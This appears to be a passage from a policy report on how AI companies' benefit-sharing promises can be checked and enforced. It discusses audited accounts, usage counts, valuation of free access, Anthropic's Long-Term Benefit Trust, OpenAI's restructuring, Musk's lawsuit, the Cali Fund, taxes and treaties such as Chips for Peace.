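| Shareholding | Trigger | Share prices | Stock exchange | Anyone |
| | Delivery | Register of shareholders | Company | The public sees large transfers |
| | Receipt | Payments out of the fund | Fund, recipients | Depends on the fund's legal form |
| | Additionality | Cuts in other aid or public spending | Governments, donors | Partly public |
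| Access programme | Trigger | Launch date and terms | Provider | Anyone |
| | Delivery | Active accounts, requests, model version | Provider | The provider, unless a contract allows an audit |
| | Receipt | Who used it and for what | Provider, clinics and schools | Each sees its own part |
| | Additionality | Use by similar people without the offer | Provider, researchers | Rarely anyone else |
| Compute grant | Trigger | Award decision | Public agency | Usually anyone |
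| | Delivery | Logs of computing jobs | Operator of the machine | Agency |
| | Receipt | Project reports | Research team | Agency, and the public if the team publishes |
| | Additionality | What rejected applicants did instead | Applicants | Researchers who ask them |

### What audited accounts reveal

A company listed on an American stock exchange has to publish accounts every quarter. Once a year, an independent auditor tests a sample of transactions and judges whether the accounts follow the accounting rules. It is therefore fairly easy to check whether a profit pledge has been triggered, provided the pledge names the measure of profit. Mowshowitz points out, for example, that Anthropic's prospectus shows a loss of about $80 billion but a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026, a gap due mainly to the charge on its convertible notes.

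The windfall clause also depends on gross world product, which statisticians estimate months late and then revise. The total is about $120 trillion if they convert currencies at market rates, but more than $200 trillion if they adjust for lower prices in poorer countries. The lowest threshold would therefore be about $120 billion or more than $200 billion, depending on the method. A contract would have to specify the method and whose estimate to use.

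The trigger for enlarging Anthropic's public benefit fund is easier to check, because it depends on the company's share price. Anyone with the closing prices can work out whether the board may add more shares.

Stock market filings exist to inform investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus addressed to the public. Filings likewise need to report benefits to the public only when they matter to investors. Anthropic would have to tell investors if its board gave the fund another 2 per cent of the company, but it would not need to mention a $50 million grant to a health ministry, which would be about 0.003 per cent of the company's value.

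Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that a stock market listing should still lead a company to disclose much more information, because investors ask questions and companies want their trust. Delaware law also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years. But the directors choose the standards for measuring that benefit, and no outsider has to confirm the results.

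### A fund that can keep its grants private

Anthropic's fund is a limited liability company (LLC), which can keep much more private than a charitable foundation. An American private foundation files an annual tax return, Form 990-PF, that anyone may read. The return lists the foundation's grants and, as an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review explains, its directors, top employees and main donors. The foundation must also disclose what it pays them and any business it does with them.

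None of these rules applies to an LLC. Patil and Brakman Reiser, in *The philanthropic LLC*, also write that an LLC's founders can take their money back and spend it on something else, whereas a gift to a foundation is irrevocable. The fund's legal form allows this, though the rules that Anthropic's board has yet to approve for the fund could forbid it.

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, and Priscilla Chan give partly through a foundation and partly through an organization that files no public return. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for 2024 is open to public inspection, so a reader can compare it with the grants the couple announce. The couple also publish a list of their other grants, but they can leave grants out, and Inside Philanthropy concludes that "we have to take their word for it".

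Anthropic's fund has the same freedom. Because it belongs to a listed company, large sales of its shares should eventually appear in the group's accounts, though probably as a total without names.

Anthropic could close most of this gap by publishing an annual list of payments and hiring an outside accountant to confirm it. Recipients could also publish what they receive. If a health ministry recorded a $50 million gift in its budget and the fund reported $80 million, the ministry or the fund would have to explain the difference.

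### Who was reached

Drug companies have long had to estimate how many people their medicines reach. *Patient centricity* (2024), a report by the Dutch non-profit Access to Medicine Foundation, found 42 methods of doing this at 20 large companies. For medicines, most of the methods start from the amount sold.

A company that sells 1.2 million packs, each with a month's tablets, can report that it treated 100,000 people for a year. If the patients stopped after six months on average, it treated 200,000 people for half as long as they needed. If a third of the packs expired in a warehouse, the true number is smaller. The companies explained the limitations of their method for only 38 per cent of the 42 approaches. In 2022 the Access to Medicine Foundation found that fewer than half of the companies tracked donated products until they reached patients. Its latest assessment, from November 2026,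 found that most companies reported reaching more patients, but in too little detail for anyone to judge the effect (Access to Medicine Foundation).

An AI provider has much better data, since its computers log each request. But it can choose which number to publish. If a programme has 1 million registered accounts, 400,000 people who have ever asked a question and 60,000 who use it every week, the provider will probably publicise the million. It may also know that an account is in Malawi without knowing whether the user is a nurse.

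A health ministry can reduce both problems if it negotiates before its clinics start using the service. It can ask for weekly counts of active users and requests at each clinic, along with the number of refusals and the model version. If the clinics use a programming interface, their own software can count the requests they send, and the ministry can compare that total with the provider's. There is no independent count for people who use the provider's app, so the ministry would have to survey them.

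Public compute is easier to check because the agency that gives away the computing hours often runs the machine or pays someone to run it. The machine's logs record how many hours each team used. If a cloud company donates the computing, the company keeps the logs, and the agency depends on the company's reports, as a clinic does.

### What a free subscription is worth

A company that gives away a service can value it at a price that makes the gift look large. For example, it could give a million people in low-income countries a free year of a $20-a-month chatbot plan and announce a gift of $240 million.

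The cost to the company is much lower. At API prices, a health worker who asks 5,000 questions a year would cost $190, so a person who asks ten questions a week would cost about $19 a year, or $19 million for everyone. The true cost is probably lower still, since those prices normally include a profit margin.

The amount the recipients would have paid without the offer is different again. If 20,000 of them would have bought the plan at full price and the other 980,000 would have paid an average of $5 a year, the total would have been $9.7 million.

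| How to value the gift | Per person | For a million people |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $240 | $240 million |
| Cost to the provider | $19 | $19 million |
| What recipients would have paid | $9.70 on average | $9.7 million |

The list price is rarely the right figure to use, because very few of these people would have paid it. The company spent $18.6 million serving the 980,000 new users and lost $4.8 million in sales, so it gave up about $23 million, a tenth of the announced gift.

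The third figure comes closer to measuring the benefit, but it understates the benefit to poor people because it depends on how much money they have. A nurse who can spare only $5 a year may use the chatbot to catch a dangerous mistake. Clinics should also measure results such as diagnostic errors, as the trial at Penda Health in Kenya did.

Similar gaps appear wherever prices differ widely, as the American and generic prices of lenacapavir do. Donated cloud credits have the same problem, because a $20 million credit buys computing priced at $20 million but usually costs the donor less, especially if the chips would otherwise have sat idle.

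### Would it have come anyway?

Additionality is the hardest of the four checks, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the promise. The best substitute is to compare the people who got the benefit with similar people who did not.

The partial lottery for Britain's smallest computing grants could provide a comparison, because its winners and losers should be much alike if researchers allow for the priority given to first-time users. Suppose that two years later 60 per cent of the winners and 45 per cent of the losers had finished their projects. The grants would then account for about 15 percentage points, or a quarter of the projects the winners finished. The winners would probably have finished the rest anyway, because some losers found other computers. A provider of free access could create a similar comparison by choosing half of a country's districts by lot and opening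 its programme there first.

Researchers cannot use a lottery to test the effect of a profit pledge, since there is only one company. They could compare the company's giving with earlier years and with similar companies that made no pledge. This is weaker evidence than a lottery would give, because a generous company may be more likely to sign a pledge.

A company can also present existing benefits as new. If it gave nonprofits a discount last year and includes the same discount in a new benefit-sharing programme, the recipients gain nothing. The simplest protection is for the company to publish a list of its existing gifts and discounts on the day it makes the promise.

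A recipient gains less than it receives if the benefit leads to cuts elsewhere. A government that receives free AI for its schools may spend less on teachers, and a donor may decide that a country with a windfall needs less aid.

### Checking without the weights

An accountant can confirm profits, transfers of shares and payments from ordinary financial records, without a copy of the model. To confirm usage, the accountant could count entries in the provider's logs, which requires neither a copy of the model nor reading anyone's conversations.

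Test accounts would make the count harder to fake. An auditor could open 200 accounts in the recipient countries, ask a known number of questions and see whether the provider's totals include them. The auditor could also ask the same difficult questions every month. A sudden drop in answer quality would suggest that the provider had switched to a cheaper model. The provider might spot the test accounts and treat them better, so the auditor would have to make them look like ordinary ones.

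Usage figures can reveal commercial secrets, such as a company's spare capacity or its largest customers. An independent accountant, like the one who examines generic manufacturers' sales of dolutegravir, can keep those secrets private and publish only agreed totals. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, argue that AI companies can probably publish more about their conduct without harming their finances, reputation or security. They accept that security may justify silence about how a company protects its weights, but see less reason for silence about its work on social problems.

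Secrecy makes promises about the models themselves hard to check. If a company pledged that its public models would be no more than six months behind its best internal one, an accountant could see that it had spent billions on computing, but not how capable the resulting models were. An inspector would have to work inside the company, see its list of models and test them. The weights would not have to leave the company, but the inspector would learn a good deal about its progress and would still depend on staff to reveal every model. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept outside evaluators inside the company, and they could do this work if their remit covered it.

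A refusal on safety grounds is also hard to check. A provider might deny a hospital in a poor country a tool that finds software weaknesses, explaining that attackers could get hold of it. That may be true, but the provider may also be short of chips or unwilling to pay to vet a customer that brings in no money. Publishing the tests behind the decision could help attackers, so only a trusted reviewer could examine them.

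Outsiders can still look for inconsistency. If the provider refuses the hospital but sells the same tool to a mining company in the same city whose security is no better, risk is a poor explanation for the refusal. To make that comparison, outsiders would need to know who applied, who was accepted and on what criteria. The provider could publish all of this without describing the tool's dangerous abilities.

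### How outside monitors have performed

The Access to Medicine Index has ranked drug companies since 2008 on their efforts to reach people in low- and middle-income countries. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *Methodology for the 2026 Access to Medicine Index* sets out 29 indicators for 20 companies, covering 113 countries and 84 diseases, conditions and pathogens. Product delivery counts for 55 per cent of the score, research for 30 and management for 15. The companies supply much of the evidence, and some of it stays confidential, so outsiders can't fully recalculate the scores.

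In the Access to Medicine Foundation's *Index ranking* for 2026, Novartis came first with 3.86 out of 5, and GSK, the majority owner of ViiV, came second. Merck & Co, which donates ivermectin, came 15th with 2.14. Gilead, which makes lenacapavir, came 16th with 2.03, and AbbVie came last with 1.29. A strength of scoring a company's whole range of products is that one famous programme does not guarantee a high rank.

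The companies ranked by the Index now have plans for access in poorer countries for 69 per cent of their products in late-stage development, more than three times the share in 2018. The Foundation believes that the Index "has contributed to changing" how companies approach access. That is plausible, but it is hard to tell how much would have changed without the Index. The same companies were also under pressure from campaigners, donors and the threat of compulsory licences, and there is no similar group of unranked companies to compare them with.

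The Index is also better at assessing what companies do than what patients gain. Only one of its 29 indicators is devoted to measuring and reporting how many patients a company reaches. The 2026 method also dropped goals for improving patients' health from its indicators on access strategies.

Wang and colleagues did something similar for AI. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting weights and reporting publicly on risks. Wang and colleagues split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words, and searched for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met.

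| | Access to Medicine Index 2026 | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 20 drug companies | 16 AI companies |
| Evidence | Company submissions and public sources | Companies' own published documents |
| Highest score | Novartis, 3.86 out of 5 | OpenAI, 83% |
| Average | 2.59 out of 5 | 53% |
| Lowest score | AbbVie, 1.29 out of 5 | Apple, 13% |
| How often | Every two years | Once |

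The six highest-scoring AI companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, and all scored at least 60 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security could receive one. Some of the 11, such as Nvidia and Palantir, are not mainly model developers, and Wang and colleagues suggest tailoring commitments to each company's business.

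The commitment closest to benefit-sharing concerned society's greatest challenges. Its three indicators covered research on problems such as climate change and cancer, training for students and workers, and help for citizens to understand AI. As the training indicator is worded, a company could earn the point with one well-documented scheme, however few people it trained. The score is therefore weak evidence that benefits were delivered or received, and no evidence that the company did anything it would not have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment and explain what they did differently because of it.

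An AI monitor modelled on the Access to Medicine Index would need usage records that companies do not publish, and funders with no stake in the result. The Access to Medicine Foundation, which produces the Index, is funded by the British and Dutch governments, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British health charity, among others, but by no drug company. However, an adviser to the drug industry's international federation sits on the committee that approves the Index's method, alongside health officials and academics from countries such as Senegal and South Africa.

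## Who can make the giver keep the promise

Suppose a monitor finds that a company paid a health ministry only $50 million of the $80 million it promised. Whether the ministry can recover the other $30 million depends on the legal form of the promise, which determines who can sue, what a judge can order and how the company could have changed the terms beforehand. The table lists the main forms, roughly from weakest to strongest, based on American law.

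| Form | Who can sue | What a court can order | How the giver can change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Investors, if a false statement cost them money | Compensation for those investors | By making a new statement |
| Charitable pledge | The charity it names | Payment, in some cases | By withdrawing it, unless a court finds it binding |
| Contract | The other party | Payment, or delivery of promised shares | Only with the other party's agreement |
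| Company charter | Shareholders with a large enough holding | An order that directors follow the charter | By a shareholder vote |
| Independent trust | Whoever the trust agreement names | An order that trustees follow the trust's purpose | As the trust agreement allows |
| Tax or statute | The government | Payment, penalties, seizure of assets | It can't, but the legislature can |
| Treaty | Other states, if they share a court | Usually a ruling that the loser may ignore | By withdrawing from the treaty |

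### Mottos and pledges

When Google went public in 2004, its prospectus included the motto "Don't Be Evil". The motto had no legal force, as Ortutay points out, and critics have since accused Google of abandoning it. American judges usually treat a motto as too vague to mislead an investor. Even when investors win a case over a prospectus, they receive the compensation, and none of it goes to the people the company promised to help.

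More precise statements can be just as weak. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would give a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The company dissolved the team ten months later, and nobody outside it had a right to claim the remaining computing time.

A pledge to a named charity can be easier to enforce. In 1921 Mary Yates Johnston promised $5,000 to Allegheny College in Pennsylvania, payable after her death. She paid $1,000 early and then changed her mind. The college sued her estate, and in 1927 New York's highest court ruled that the estate owed the rest. The court reasoned that the college had taken on a duty to name a fund after her when it accepted the first $1,000. American courts still disagree about how much a charity must do in return before a pledge binds the donor. Anthropic's founders have not decided who will get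 the shares they pledged, so no charity could bring a case like the college's.

The law is much stricter once a donor has handed the money over. The donor can't take it back, and the state's attorney general can go to court if the charity misuses it.

### A contract with someone outside the company

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the windfall clause as a contract between a company and a distributor so that the distributor could sue if the company didn't pay. This works only if the distributor is independent. Anthropic wholly owns its public benefit fund, so if the two signed a contract, Anthropic would control both sides and could cancel it at any time. A health ministry that expected money from the distributor could usually sue the company only if the contract clearly gave it that right.

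The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows how an owner can get around a contract that protects a mission. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes what followed, drawing on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. In 2021 the board decided to stop licensing the brand to its Israeli manufacturer. Several American states sold their pension funds' Unilever holdings in response, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever permanently gave the manufacturer the right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board had wanted to prevent.

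The board sued, but a federal judge refused to block the deal because the board had not shown irreparable harm. The two sides settled a few months later. A distributor with a claim to a fixed share of profits would have an easier case, since a judge can calculate what the company owes. But if the company sold its technology first, the distributor would face the same problem as the ice cream board.

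### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. By 2019 it needed more money for computing than it could raise in donations, so it set up a company that the charity controlled and investors could buy into. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any further profit would go to the charity. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors.

The cap was set in private agreements between the company, its investors and the nonprofit. The parties could change those agreements, and members of the public could not sue to preserve the cap. According to press reports in 2023, a revision let the cap rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate it would double in about four years and grow sixfold in ten.

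In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace the cap with ordinary shares and become a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It argued that it would need far more capital and that investors wanted a conventional structure. Altman later added that a cap had made sense when a single developer looked likely to dominate, but not with many strong competitors. In an open letter, former employees, law professors and others objected that OpenAI would give up safeguards, including the cap, that the charity held for the public's benefit.

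The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have asked a court to stop its restructuring. After talks with both, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

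### What the public lost and gained

Let V be the total value that OpenAI eventually produces for its owners, and C the combined limit on what investors and staff could have received under the cap. The old arrangement would have given the nonprofit nothing until V passed C, and V − C after that. The new one gives it 0.26 × V. The nonprofit receives the same amount under both when V = C ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times C. OpenAI has not published C, so the table assumes it is $1 trillion. The table also leaves out the extra shares.

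| Value produced for owners (V) | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The public gave up most of its claim on an enormous success in exchange for a larger share of a moderate one. Defenders of the change can point out that the shares now have a market value, and that the old claim might never have paid anything, especially if the cap kept rising by 20 per cent a year. Critics answer that the cap existed for the extreme case, in which a single company takes much of the world's income and the public most needs a share. Both are right about the arithmetic. Anyone who thinks AI could make a few companies as rich as the windfall clause provides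 for should regard the exchange as a bad one, although the extra shares reduce the loss.

The attorneys general also obtained conditions on how OpenAI is governed. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general required the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major governance changes.

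Ellen Aprill, a scholar of charity law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she warned that many people sit on both boards and that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit this overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

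Fried is more sceptical. He told Gioino that the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the nonprofit's directors were in November 2023, when they fired Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. The directors had an undisputed legal right to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its staff. Fried also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the 2025 agreement if the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public.

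Only the attorneys general can enforce these conditions. Both hold elected office, so a successor could be less committed to the agreement or consent to weakening it. The conditions mostly concern control and safety, and the Foundation's directors still choose how much money to give away and to whom.

### Elon Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in August 2024. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for its intended purpose, and that OpenAI had broken that duty by becoming a profit-making business. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion into OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. That is more than the foundation's shares were worth in October 2025. He also asked the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to dismantle the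 profit-making company. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had donated without conditions, so there was no trust to enforce.

A time limit decided the case instead. A claim for breach of a charitable trust must start within three years, so Musk had to show that he did not know of the breach before 5 August 2021. According to the Daily Journal, Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the profit caps. OpenAI pointed out that Musk had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had set up the profit-making company in 2019. Before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case on this ground because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

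On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Swift and Miller (2026), in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, report that the verdict was advisory but that the judge followed it. Microsoft won on the same ground. Fortune (2026) and others reported that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise. Musk announced an appeal.

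It therefore remains undecided whether a donor can hold a charity to its founding promise in this way. The time limit for suing makes it much harder to enforce a promise that a company abandons in stages. OpenAI changed its structure in 2019, its investment terms in 2023 and its ownership in 2025, and a donor who waited to see the outcome lost the right to sue over the first change. A benefit-sharing contract could reduce this problem by setting separate payments with their own due dates, so that each missed payment gives the recipient a new claim.

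### Who can sue Anthropic's directors

Anthropic wrote its public purpose into its charter when it became a public benefit corporation. In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most major American company cases, held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that directors of traditional corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", while those of a public benefit corporation "must balance" other interests too (Gadinis, 2026).

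The ruling protects directors who choose to spend money on the public. Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Twitter, whose directors could not refuse Musk's very high offer in 2022 even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that concern into account.

People affected by a public benefit corporation can't sue it for neglecting them. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests, and in a listed company they need to own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the closing price on 23 November, $2 million bought about 23,000 Anthropic shares. A campaign group with that much money could gain the right to sue. It would probably lose, because judges defer to almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in it. A board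 could defend giving clinics 1 per cent of profits as easily as giving them 10 per cent.

When Anthropic introduced its trust, it acknowledged that public benefit status does not make directors directly accountable to anyone except shareholders or align their incentives with the public's interests. The status is also reversible. Since 2020, Delaware has let shareholders convert a public benefit corporation into an ordinary company by a simple majority vote, unless the charter requires more.

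### Seven directors and two special shares

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give people without a financial interest in the company power over its board. The trust has one special share, called Class T, which the trustees use to elect directors. The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic themselves. Four of the five places are filled, by Shah, who chairs the trust; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; Richard Fontaine, who runs a think tank on national security; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Zinner reports that the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely.

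Another special share, Class F, belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues, but no claim on profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still have a say in how the Class F share votes. If no majority of the founders agrees, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears if the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

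The board has seven seats. The trust elects three directors by itself, and shareholders elect another three, whom the founders choose in practice. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment and any removal. Anthropic expects the founders to control that committee. Stock exchanges normally require independent directors on it, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains that the trust's power to elect a majority makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt from this rule. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee. The trust therefore needs the founders' consent to fill the seat that gives it a majority.

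### What lawyers think the trust can do

The trust can replace three directors at any time and refuse to nominate a seventh it distrusts. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that it has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees could not, for example, order the public benefit fund to pay a clinic or tell the board to add 2 per cent of the company's shares to the fund. They could only choose directors who favoured doing so. Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to make the effort to remove them and might not manage to remove a majority.

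In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explain the legal design, which they helped Anthropic draft. The trust is a purpose trust, which means the trustees manage it for a stated aim instead of for particular people. The aim is humanity's long-term benefit, but no member of the public can sue a careless trustee, as children or grandchildren can in a family trust. Under the 2023 agreement, the company can enforce the trust, and so can shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

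That agreement also gave the trustees a broad right to information from Anthropic, though the company could withhold it to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees could use this right to check promises, for example by asking how many people in poor countries use a free service, but nothing obliges them to publish the answer.

A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe, and the required majority grows over time. Fried likes the arrangement because it makes trustees careful. He expects them to back down if investors strongly object, so they can push the company in a direction but "can't go too far". Investors value that limit, but it is a weakness for anyone relying on a costly promise, because shareholders who would pay for a generous gift could threaten to remove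 the trust that supported it.

The stock market listing has changed who could do this. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, since employees hold shares that vote on a few reserved matters. Stokel-Walker thinks changing the structure would be very hard because so many parties have to agree. Outsiders can't easily settle the point because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer loops examined the charter in force before the listing, found no way in it for other shareholders to overrule the trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the unpublished agreement. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, also criticizes the trust's undisclosed terms.

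Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such decisions is "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The trustees' character will matter more after the founders leave, because the founders' special share will lapse while the trust keeps its own. The board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so that no buyer could replace all the directors at once. A promise of benefits that took effect in 2045 would depend on trustees whom nobody has chosen yet.

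### The Cali Fund

Companies can also pay into a common fund at rates that governments recommend but do not enforce. In 2024, at United Nations biodiversity talks in Cali, Colombia, governments designed such a fund for businesses that profit from genetic data. Laboratories around the world post the DNA sequences of plants, animals and microbes in free public databases. A drug company can use a sequence from a Brazilian frog without visiting Brazil or asking its permission, so Brazil usually gets nothing for protecting the frog.

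Governments suggested that companies pay 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. The rates apply to large companies in sectors that depend on genetic data, including drugs, cosmetics, plant breeding and related AI services. A company counts as large if it exceeds two of three limits: $20 million in assets, $50 million in annual sales and $5 million in annual profit, averaged over three years. Public research institutions are exempt. At least half the money should go to indigenous peoples and local communities.

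A drug company with $50 billion in sales and $10 billion in profit would owe $50 million under the revenue rate or $100 million under the profit rate. The revenue rate would avoid most of the windfall clause's disputes over profit. If AI companies accepted a similar rate on all their sales, a company with Anthropic's recent revenue would owe about $68 million a year even while it made an operating loss.

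The fund opened in February 2025. Its first payment, $1,000 from a start-up called TierraViva AI, arrived that November. At the suggested rate, a company with $1 million in revenue would pay $1,000, but companies that small are not expected to pay. In the nine months before that payment, none of the large drug, seed and cosmetics companies had paid anything.

Companies had good reasons to wait. A company that paid would have higher costs than its competitors and get little in return beyond a certificate and some goodwill. Some countries have their own laws on genetic resources, so a company could worry about paying twice. The United States, home to many of the companies concerned, has never joined the biodiversity treaty. WHO can withhold flu samples from a company that refuses to pay, but the fund has nothing to withhold because the databases are free to everyone. Countries that want AI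 companies to pay voluntarily would have the same problem.

### A tax as the alternative

A government can tax a company without its consent. Tax officials can inspect accounts, add penalties and seize assets. Every competitor in the country also pays the same rate, which removes companies' main reason for staying out of a voluntary fund.

A tax is a much worse way to send money abroad, which is largely why O'Keefe and colleagues preferred a contract. A company with profits of $2.4 trillion would owe about $504 billion under the 21 per cent American federal tax, about twice the $250.8 billion it would owe under the windfall clause. But foreign aid has long been only about 1 per cent of American federal spending. If Congress divided the new revenue the same way, about $5 billion would go abroad, while the distributor could spend the whole $250.8 billion there.

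A legislature could earmark a tax for people in other countries, as France has done on a small scale. In 2006 it began to charge airline passengers a levy of a few euros on most tickets, which helped to fund Unitaid, the agency that later founded the Medicines Patent Pool. The levy shows that voters can accept such a tax, but earmarks don't last by themselves. France roughly tripled the rates in 2025, largely to reduce its own budget deficit.

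Even a law that requires spending abroad can be unenforceable. In 2015 Britain made it a legal duty to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on aid. If the government misses the target, a minister must explain why to Parliament, and the act rules out any other remedy. The government cut aid to 0.5 per cent in 2021 without repealing the act. Governments can change tax rates just as easily, as Congress did in 2017 when it cut the federal tax on company profits from 35 to 21 per cent.

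Poorer countries could tax foreign AI companies themselves, but they have little power to collect. A company that serves Malawi from a data centre abroad may have no office or bank account in Malawi for the tax authority to seize. Blocking the service would hurt Malawian users more than the company. Larger countries have also dropped such taxes under pressure. Canada cancelled a tax on digital services in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. India ended its 6 per cent levy on online advertising in April 2025, while it was trying to avoid American tariffs.

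### Treaties between states

A treaty could give poorer countries the right to tax companies they can't tax on their own. In October 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published the text of such a treaty, which would cover multinationals with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10 per cent. Countries where a company's customers live could together tax a quarter of its profit above that margin.

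Suppose an AI company had $800 billion in revenue and a 15 per cent margin. Its profit would be $120 billion, about the level at which the windfall clause would first apply, and $40 billion of that would be above a 10 per cent margin. Governments could share the right to tax a quarter of that $40 billion, or $10 billion, in proportion to the company's sales in each country. A country with 0.01 per cent of the sales could tax only $1 million of profit. A poor country with few paying customers would therefore gain very little, even if many of its people used the free version.

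The treaty never took effect. It needed ratification by countries that are home to most of the companies concerned, which gave the United States a veto. In January 2025 Trump declared that the agreement behind the treaty had no force in the United States. Countries have since been negotiating a separate tax convention at the United Nations, but the American delegation walked out of those talks in February 2025.

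Even a treaty in force is only as strong as the remedy for breaking it. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, complained to the World Trade Organization that the United States had broken a trade promise by shutting out its online gambling companies. Antigua won, but the United States kept the restrictions and began formally withdrawing the promise. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending up to $21 million a year of American intellectual property rights, such as copyrights and patents. Antigua has never used that permission. A country that won a similar case over AI could copy American films or patented drugs, but it could not copy a model whose weights are secret.

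## Benefits offered to states in exchange for restraint

Antigua won its case but had little that the United States needed. A country that could build advanced AI itself, or that makes essential parts of AI chips, has more bargaining power. Several writers have proposed that the leading AI states offer such countries a share of AI's benefits in exchange for restraint.

In return for these benefits, a state would accept safety rules for AI within its borders, prevent others from obtaining dangerous systems, or give up building rival systems. These promises would demand much more of some states than of others. Malawi has no large AI developers, so it would lose almost nothing by adopting rules for them. China would have to limit one of its most important industries and, its leaders might think, its defences. No court could enforce such a deal, so it would last only as long as both sides preferred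 it to the alternative.

### Proposals for a bargain

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies found a group whose members make three commitments. Members would regulate their most advanced AI systems to common standards that cover only catastrophic risks. Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. All members would also work to keep high-risk systems from non-members, mainly by controlling exports of chips and access to large amounts of cloud computing.

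A member that broke the rules could lose access to the most advanced hardware and software. The threat is serious because the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. An international body would set the standards, and national governments would write them into law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance, as they do at civilian nuclear sites under the International Atomic Energy Agency.

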